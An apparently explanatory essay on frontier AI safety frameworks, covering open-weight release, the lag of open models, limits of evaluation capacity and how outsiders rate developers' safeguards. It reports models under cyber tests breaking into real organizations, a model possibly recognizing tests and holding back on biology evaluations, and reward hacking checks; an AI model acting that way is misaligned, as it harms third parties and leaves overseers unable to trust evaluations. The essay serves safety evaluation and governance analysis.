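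The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint evaluation by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber operations and that its safeguards didn't prevent this. Skilled attackers could have removed those safeguards anyway, so the safeguards' weakness matters mostly for people who would have given up after a refusal.

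### The case for releasing weights anyway

Defenders of open release argue that a new model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already get. They say that if an attacker can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. It gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public. OpenAI found that on most biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. On the SecureBio tests, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained for harmful use scored only about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI hadn't trained the rival models in the same way, so the true difference was probably smaller.

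Releasing model weights also has benefits. Users can adapt an open model to their needs, keep their data on their own computers, and study how the model works. All the research on lasting safeguards described above relied on access to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues also list wider distribution of power as a benefit, since open weights keep a few companies from controlling all access to the technology.

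In an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that American open models should be the best in the world and called for removing the hurdles they face. Developers who can't get a good American model may well choose a Chinese one, and an American company that withholds its weights has no influence over how safe that model is.

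This argument is weaker for a model that outperforms what is already available than for one that only matches it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has said that Muse Spark 1.3 is ahead of any current Chinese model, according to The Next Web. If he is right, publishing its weights would give attackers something new, and Meta couldn't defend the release by pointing to Chinese competitors.

Small additions can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each improved on the best open model by 4 points, the total gain would be 40 points, although no single release had added much. A framework that compares each release only with the previous one could permit this indefinitely. OpenAI avoided the problem with gpt-oss by also checking whether the model reached High, a standard that doesn't change when competitors release models.

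Meta's framework guards against it in another way. Meta counts an outcome as new if people couldn't bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. By this baseline, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous even if a competitor has already released a similar one. Meta would therefore have to change or ignore its baseline to justify publishing a High model by pointing to similar models.

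### How soon open models catch up

The same comparison matters to companies that never publish weights, because safeguards on a hosted model keep a dangerous capability from the public only until someone releases an open model with the same capability.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's index of general capabilities, where the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

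On cyber tasks alone, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the cyber gap at six to seven months as of October 2026.

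To illustrate what these figures could mean for a threshold, the last column adds each estimated lag to September 2026, when OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | When an open model would match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months | March–July 2027 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months on average | January 2027 |
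| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | January–April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | March–April 2027 |

These dates are rough and may be too early. Astra could be further ahead of its rivals than earlier closed models were. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would stretch Epoch's four months to nearly eight. But it also says that private tests may exaggerate the gap if testers use outside companies that run the open models badly. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

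Some promised safeguards take years to build, so even a one-year lag would be short by comparison. Even if OpenAI keeps every promise it has made about Astra, its safeguards may only delay the danger, because an attacker could get similar help from another company's model in 2027.

A delay helps more against some threats than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before the next open model could exploit them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves them less time. In biology, a few months probably helps less, since governments can't protect the public from a new disease as quickly as developers can patch software. But open models could lag further behind in biology than in general capabilities. If their developers filtered the training data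 well, the models could catch up in programming and mathematics but still lack the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

Open-weight developers could also use their lag behind closed models to give others time to prepare. When a closed model crosses a capability threshold, a developer could promise not to publish an equally capable model for a stated period, such as a year. It could keep this promise without new technology, and outsiders could check it by comparing release dates and test results. The delay would protect people only if the other leading open-weight developers waited too.

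## Whether evaluations can keep up with releases

If an open-weight developer promised to wait a year after a closed model crossed a threshold, someone would need to establish fairly quickly that the model had crossed it. Every other if-then commitment also depends on timely evaluations.

These tests take time, and developers are releasing models quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Opus 5 on July 24, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. The gaps between announcements were 45, 39 and 21 days.

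### What developers have to test, and when

When a safeguard is due usually determines when a developer has to test the model. OpenAI's framework requires tests for the High level before deployment and for the Critical level during training. Anthropic used to run full rounds of evaluations on a fixed schedule, and now publishes regular Risk Reports as well as system cards for new models.

Governments have begun to require some of this. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the measures that call for developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. METR's January 2026 reference on such rules, written for staff at AI companies, also covers SB 315 in Illinois.

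Under the Californian law, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default. But the law lets the developer choose the tests. A company short of time can run quicker ones and probably still comply, as long as its own framework allows them.

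### What an evaluation uses up

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind a well-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR first sets up access to the model. If the model is unreleased, this includes setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. Staff then use a small set of practice tasks to work out how to get the best performance from the model, including which software to use to give it tools. Finally, they run the main test, in which the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all.

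Those attempts take about a day in theory, but METR has to restart some of them when the equipment breaks or a task turns out to need fixing. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Software flags suspicious attempts, and several people review them. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR can do this only because it already has the tasks, which are expensive to make. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of them, to find out how long each one takes a person. Even with the tasks ready, METR says its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. By August 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

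Developers have more money than METR and can assign more people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers from other areas. This suggests that a large company can expand its safety staff within a year, though the figure covers all safety research and doesn't show how much testing capacity grew.

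### A trial with 153 novices

Some evaluations take much longer. A model can do very well on written biology questions and still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory, who has to handle living cells and notice when something has gone wrong. To find out whether a model helps with this work, researchers have to have amateurs try it in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which someone with an ordinary account could not have turned off.

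The participants worked alone. They were trained in safety and in using AI models, but received no protocols or other instruction, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. If every participant had attended every session, they would have spent a combined total of nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory.

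Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps in the procedures.

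Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what novices could do, though it can't rule out a real benefit.

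The trial provides much less evidence about later models than about those it tested. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the trial's first session. Anthropic, which supported the trial, says the results remain ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The age of the models matters mainly because the result was reassuring, and a newer model may be dangerous even if older ones were not. A finding of danger would usually still hold after the next release. If models from 2025 had doubled the number of novices who succeeded, there would be reason to suspect that models from 2026 are dangerous too, without repeating the trial. Slow studies are therefore better suited to confirming a danger than to clearing a new model for release.

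Some of the delay was avoidable. The laboratory work took 57 days, but another 180 passed before publication. A developer could ask for the main result as soon as the researchers had it, without waiting for the paper. The developer couldn't save much time on the laboratory work, because that depends on how fast cells grow.

### Two teams or late results

Suppose a study takes 60 days and a developer releases a model every 30 days. When the second model comes out, the team studying the first is halfway through. To study every model, the developer needs a second team. With one team, it has to skip every other model or let a queue build up, and after 360 days it would have released 12 models and finished studying six.

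A second team keeps studies from queuing, but each result still arrives 60 days after its study begins, by which time the developer has released two more models. To get results before the model's release, evaluators need a nearly final version 60 days earlier, and the developer can't change it much after that.

The number of teams is the length of the study divided by the time between releases, rounded up. Anthropic's three gaps between releases in the summer of 2026 averaged 35 days, and the shortest was 21. The table applies both figures to real studies, including METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That assessment took 11 weeks, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

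| Study | Length | Teams needed with a release every 35 days | Teams needed with a release every 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon test | 7–14 days | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory sessions of the novice trial | 57 days | 2 | 3 |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | 77 days | 3 | 4 |
| Novice trial, from first session to publication | 237 days | 7 | 12 |

The last row assumes that the same people do everything from the first session to the paper. Nobody has proposed a laboratory trial for every release, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why developers can't realistically promise that in their frameworks.

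The gaps between Anthropic's releases also don't show how long it tested each model or whether it rushed any one test. A company can work on several models at once, so it could have spent two months testing Opus 5.5 even though it had released Fable 5.1 only three weeks earlier. Short gaps do mean the company needs more evaluators.

A developer also decides when to release its models. If it has one evaluation team and each study takes 60 days, it can keep a promise to study every model by releasing no more than one every 60 days. Delaying a release requires no new science, so someone who wants requirements to follow the risk would say that evaluation capacity is hardly a question of feasibility. That is mostly right for customer releases, but less helpful for risks that begin inside the company, because a model can be stolen or can speed up AI research while its evaluation is still under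 way.

### Tests that run out of range

A quick test is only useful while models still fail some of it. By January 2026, METR had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). METR said in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it needed to build much longer ones.

The measurements were also becoming less stable. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR warned that results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as models neared the top of the scale. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, so a single broken task could noticeably change a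 model's result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated test on November 20. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

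So METR was able to extend its range, but the update came a little over six months after the warning. The original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would have roughly tripled in that time.

A new test also becomes too easy as models improve. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a test must include tasks eight times as long as today's horizon to remain useful for a year. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, that means tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Having three people each do 50 such tasks, to establish how long the tasks take, would require almost ten person-years of work.

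One contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum discussion, argues that METR's old measure may at some point not be worth maintaining, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained and so is hard to turn into a fair test. The contributor suggests having AI estimate task difficulty, finding cheaper ways to collect data from people, or observing how people use AI in their work.

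Tests based on real work do seem hard enough for models to fail. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general index of capabilities. But such a test measures usefulness to one research organization, and a developer would still have to work out what a score implies for a capability threshold.

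Evaluators also need more time when they suspect that a model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, because they have to build more realistic tests or find some way to check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly worse on one group of biology tests, and thezvi worries that it might have held back. The drop could easily have an innocent cause.

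### Signs of strain

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be true, since automation speeds up some tests much more than others.

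Other developers published their results late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a model card in April 2025, and critics said the card gave too little detail on safety. xAI released Grok 4 that July and didn't publish a model card until August. A late report is weaker evidence of strain than a shortened test, because a company may have finished testing and been slow to write up the results. But outsiders couldn't tell whether testing was finished when people were already using the models.

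The clearest case came on July 23, 2026, when Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations because models under test had got into the systems of real organizations, not because of a staff shortage. A week later it disclosed that three Claude models, one of them internal, had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

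A cyber test has to resemble a real network closely enough to give meaningful results, but it also has to be sealed off from every real network. Sealing it off gets harder as models get better at breaking into systems. Within a few months, two of the best-funded developers in the world failed to do so, so a smaller company probably could not run the same tests safely alone.

Anthropic has since resumed the evaluations. It announced Opus 5 the day after the halt, presumably with most of that model's testing already done. But halting a whole category of tests can easily use up the time available before the next release. A company that promises cyber tests for every model should also state in its framework what it will do if it can't run them safely, and the obvious answer is to hold the model back.

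### Letting AI do the testing

Automation has already worked for some evaluations, such as Anthropic's search for jailbreaks. Software can easily check whether a jailbreak succeeded, so the system can try many ideas without waiting for a person.

Designing a test is harder to automate. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations and had its staff score them, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. OpenAI has seen a similar pattern in its own research. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT. (Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.)

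For now, AI can speed up tests that people have already designed. This helps developers test frequent releases, but it doesn't fix tests that have become too easy to measure what newer models can do. This limit may not last, because OpenAI's agents are improving quickly. In October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Automating more of the evaluation process loses some of the comparison with human performance. If an AI estimates that a task would take an expert 100 hours, and no expert has ever done it, the resulting time horizon rests partly on the AI's estimate instead of a measurement of human work. A model used to judge closely related models may also overlook the same problems they do. METR still has people review the attempts its software flags, and dropping that review to save time would probably be a mistake.

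### Testing one model in place of another

A developer can also test one model thoroughly and apply the result to others. This is fairly safe when the tested model is the stronger one. If a large model can't help a novice make a weapon, a smaller model trained on the same data probably can't either.

Applying a result to a later model is riskier. Anthropic once planned to do this with a sixfold safety margin but found that it couldn't make the necessary predictions with confidence. OpenAI would have missed two changes if it had relied on its tests of GPT-6 Astra when it released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. It determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It also noticed that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

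Even models released together can differ. GPT-6.2 Sol, which shares a system card with GPT-6.2 Astra, did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. A developer could still run slow tests, such as a laboratory trial, on a stand-in model and run quick tests on every model. It would then depend on the quick tests to detect when the stand-in no longer represents the new model.

### Applying safeguards without waiting for proof

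Anthropic says its models pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly and easily, which leaves the size of the risk unclear. The company applied its ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

This greatly reduces the testing a developer must do before it acts. A developer that waits for proof of danger needs something like the novice trial first, while one that acts when it can't rule out danger needs only a quick test that the model passes. It can then run a slow study to decide whether to relax the safeguards. If the study takes eight months and the result is ambiguous, the safeguards will have been in place throughout.

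Classifiers block some legitimate requests from harmless users, and the danger they guard against may not exist. The developer also gives up evidence that could persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but it now says that its own uncertainty makes for a weak case. A company has good reason to protect its own model when it can't rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is a poor argument for making a competitor do the same.

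More importantly, developers can apply a safeguard without proof that a model needs it only if the safeguard exists, as ASL-3 did. If it doesn't, taking precautions means pausing, which few companies are likely to accept on ambiguous evidence. Developers therefore need the best evaluations for the thresholds whose safeguards are furthest out of reach, but those are also the thresholds for which tests such as METR's have been reaching the limit of what they can measure.

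### Reporting on a schedule

Finally, a developer can assess all its models together every few months. At an average of 35 days between releases, one report every six months could cover about five models. Evaluators would have a predictable deadline and could spend their time on the questions that matter most.

METR's assessment at Anthropic shows that a longer study can stay useful after a new model is released. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the point of fitting two years of progress into one, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez says METR received internal test scores and data on training, and interviewed staff. It studied the company's progress across many models, including three unreleased ones that were better than any public model. A new release would have made a trial of one model obsolete, but it gave METR another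 data point.

METR's best guess in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR had unusually good access for 11 weeks, but it cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, so the assessment did not reach a definite answer.

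METR's answer also came late, on November 5, about six weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the finished assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The three estimates all fall within METR's range, so they don't prove that anything changed between September and November. But if Cotra is right, some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for that threshold were due before anyone outside the company could say so.

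If a developer reports on a fixed schedule, a model released the day after a six-month report could be in use for half a year before the next one covers it. The developer can reduce this problem by running quick tests on each release and promising an extra report if one of them gives an unexpected result. Most developers could keep this modest promise, but it works only while the quick tests can still produce unexpected results.

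## How outsiders can judge whether a developer can deliver

METR needed 11 weeks of unusually good access to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and it could still give only a range. Most raters have no such access, so they judge whether a developer can deliver a promised safeguard from what anyone can read or test. Alaga and colleagues suggest questions for raters to ask about difficulty, competence and resources, but raters can answer some of these much better than others from public evidence.

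### Public evidence for each indicator

A rater doesn't need the company's help to research how hard a safeguard is to build, because that depends on the task. The most convincing evidence is that another developer has already built the safeguard and outsiders have tried to break it. Filters that stop amateurs meet this standard, as FAR.AI's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed. A published method is weaker evidence when only its inventors have tested it, since some defenses for open-weight models did much worse when other people tested them. A design that nobody has built, such as RAND's SL5 inference center, is weaker still, because building it could reveal unexpected problems.

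Another developer's promise is even weaker evidence that a developer can deliver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that such commitments are impractical. Its examples are publishing detailed capability thresholds and hiring outside auditors, which a company can do by deciding to. The argument fails for safeguards that nobody has built, such as the protection against states that Anthropic promised and later stopped promising.

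A rater also has to judge whether the safeguard will be ready in time, and can check this roughly by comparing the deadline with how long other developers needed. Anthropic took about seven months to go from a published plan for ASL-3 to activating it, and the strongest misuse safeguards took more than a year. A developer that has nothing in place and promises to match those safeguards within three months is probably too optimistic.

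The most useful public evidence of a developer's competence is a list of its earlier promises with their original deadlines, like the one Anthropic publishes for its past roadmap goals. Those promises should involve work similar to what the developer is promising now. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest jailbreak defenses that FAR.AI tested, but both failed to keep models being tested from breaking into real organizations.

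Hiring and partnerships are harder to interpret. If a company advertises for a hardware security specialist, it wants the skill but may not have it yet. A partner can supply a missing skill, but only if it does the work in question. SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework. That may have improved the framework, but it isn't evidence that G42 can build the safeguards.

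Resources are the hardest to see from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, leaves out spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. Companies sometimes announce increases, such as the 100 or more employees Anthropic is moving to safety projects, but a rater who doesn't know the starting figure can't tell whether the new total is enough. The staffing minimum that Williams and Freund propose would give outsiders a total to check.

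### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, for judging whether a developer will deliver something it hasn't built yet.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own wording | What the developer promises, how firmly, and by when | Whether anyone has started the work |
| The developer's reports on its safeguards | Which safeguards it believes are running and how it tested them | Mistakes it hasn't noticed or doesn't want to mention |
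| Independent tests through ordinary access | Whether a finished safeguard stops particular attacks | Progress on internal or unfinished safeguards |
| Outside review of the developer's internal evidence | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from that evidence | Anything the developer left out |
| An audit with access to staff, accounts and systems | Who is doing the work, with how much money, and how far they have got | Whether unsolved research will succeed by the deadline |

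A developer's report can be honest and still be wrong, as Anthropic's mistaken belief that it was filtering contractor traffic showed.

Independent tests would rank higher if the question were whether a finished safeguard works. An auditor who confirms that a classifier is running and has staff assigned to it learns less about how well it resists jailbreaks than someone who spends a month trying to break it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports that FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, so a rater can compare developers directly. But testers can't attack a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, so for a promise due in two years, these tests show only how well the developer has done similar work.

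Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish.

Even a thorough audit can't fully establish how hard a safeguard will be to deliver. In 2025, an auditor could have counted the people at Anthropic working on protection from state attackers, but would still have had to guess when suitable chips would be available.

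### Scoring a framework by its text

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 developers that had published a safety framework, as they promised in Seoul. They wrote 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas that count equally. A company could score from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the subject, to 100% on each criterion. One researcher initially scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements.

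| Developer | Overall | Risk treatment (safeguards) | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
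| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, which other industries took decades to develop. They argue that higher scores are feasible now, because a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%.

This shows only that companies can feasibly write the commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed, and that companies may not follow through. A company could copy the best passages from its competitors' frameworks and reach 54% without getting any better at protecting its weights. Anthropic earned its leading score with version 2.2 of its policy, which still called for protection against states. The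 company later decided it couldn't promise that protection alone.

The wording of the scale makes this easy to miss. A score of 100% means, among other things, that "implementation is exemplary," although the researchers read only the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), an article about ratings that SaferAI published in July of that year, explained the top score in much the same way. Its readers could easily have taken the percentages as a measure of what companies had done. (SaferAI has continued to update its ratings, most recently in July 2026.)

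The study is still useful for judging feasibility. A company that adopted all of the best practices would score 75% in governance, while the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis, it would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some methods of analyzing AI risk may still be under development. If so, a developer can't easily blame weak governance on difficulty. The median score for having an executive who oversees risk was 0%, though appointing one requires no research.

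They also give lower scores for phrases such as "may consider," and find that developers tend to promise safeguards without specifying them in advance. Nobody can estimate how hard it will be to build a safeguard that the developer hasn't described. A high score therefore means that a rater has something definite to examine.

### Grading by a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged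 the grades.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies without a published framework received a D- or an F.

Some of the evidence bears on feasibility, although it is not one of the 37 indicators. When grading risk assessment, the panel considered the tests companies had carried out, not the ones they had promised, and completed tests are evidence of competence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received slightly higher framework grades because they have dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a framework. The survey also includes questions about safety teams. But since the reviewers chose their own weights, a reader can't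 tell how much a company's capacity affected its grade.

A low grade may also reflect a lack of disclosure. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which for the first time didn't answer the survey. xAI may have such a team but has given outsiders little evidence of it. The institute also acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

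The institute's index and the study by Stelling and colleagues can rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, for example on monitoring after release. The institute also considers research and testing, and it put Google DeepMind well ahead. Its broader evidence is probably the better guide to feasibility, since a company that has already done similar work is more likely to manage the next task than one that has only described it well.

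The panel's standards also differ from those of the feasibility test. The institute urges Anthropic to restore the pause commitment it dropped. If Anthropic restored it but couldn't afford a long pause, its framework might earn a better grade from the panel and a worse one for feasibility.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply their rubric. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion from A to F, and the organizers average the grades. In a Delphi study, the experts fill out the same survey, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, and discuss them in a workshop, after which they can change their grades. In an audit, the graders have access to confidential information and can interview key staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests.

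Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for judging feasibility. This makes sense for competence and resources, because only someone with inside access can see a company's budget or whether half the positions on its safety team are unfilled. Audits help less with judging difficulty, because access to one developer won't reveal when a supplier's next chip will be ready or whether an open research problem can be solved.

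A Delphi study is better suited to those questions. RAND's experts, for example, were split between those who thought SL3 was enough against every attacker and those who thought no defense was. A survey that averaged their answers would have given a middling grade that neither group believed. A workshop could at least have established whether they disagreed about the defenses or about the attackers. However, Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move toward the views of leading experts instead of the strongest arguments.

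A rater could combine the methods by asking a panel when a safeguard is likely to be possible and asking an auditor whether the developer is preparing for that date. The audit is the main obstacle because it takes longer than the panel, may cost more, and works only if the developer cooperates. Auditors also have some reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them.

### Why security is the hardest case

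Anyone with an account can test a misuse filter, but outsiders can't legally test weight security by trying to steal the weights. A developer can't easily prove how secure its weights are either, because a description of the defenses detailed enough to convince skeptics would also help someone steal the weights.

Other industries partly solve this problem by showing the details to an inspector and publishing only the result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares American rules for protecting nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records and other sensitive assets. Until their legal authority expired in 2023, the rules for chemical facilities set 18 security objectives. Each high-risk facility wrote its own plan for meeting them, and government officials reviewed the plan.

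Reviewing a security plan is much like testing its feasibility, because the reviewer can check before anything goes wrong whether the measures are adequate and suit the site. But the result depends on the reviewer's judgment, and organizations without a security team may struggle to write a good plan.

The study also gives good reason to distrust companies' assessments of themselves. In the early years of the American rules on health records, the government relied mainly on such assessments. When officials began auditing a sample of organizations, they found widespread violations and, in many cases, a lack of basic protections. The Department of Defense initially let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, its auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. Some didn't even use multifactor authentication.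 The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

Meeting those requirements was far easier than protecting model weights from a state. Many of the organizations were also small, while the leading AI developers have plenty of money and expertise, so lack of means is a poorer excuse for them. But when an AI developer reports meeting its own security standard, it has usually both written the standard and checked its own compliance. That arrangement is even weaker than the ones that failed in health care and defense.

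Inspecting AI developers should be easier in one respect, because there are so few of them. The health-records rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point only 60 investigators enforced them. A small team could visit every frontier developer each year, if it could recruit people who understand both AI and state-level attacks.

A certificate can also give false comfort. In the payment card industry, some tools used to scan merchants' systems did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so some businesses received certificates despite serious security holes. An AI certificate would need to be based on more than an automated scan.

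Mitch and colleagues outline several systems for checking AI developers' security. In the strictest, developers of high-risk models would submit security plans for government approval and undergo inspections, and government experts would try to break in. In a voluntary version, an industry group would list certified companies in a public registry after outside audits. Either system could give outsiders a fairly credible answer without publishing details that would help thieves. The researchers think the government version would achieve the most security but burden companies the most, though they had too little public data on security performance to tell which approach works best in practice.

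### What the law and embedded evaluators add

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice must give a framework to the AI Office, the body that oversees general-purpose models.

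Requiring developers to publish or submit a framework produces the weakest kind of evidence in the ranking above, because a framework shows only what a developer promises. Fines may make those promises more realistic, since a company has less reason to include a commitment it expects to break, but they also give it a reason to word its commitments vaguely. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, so fines may have little effect.

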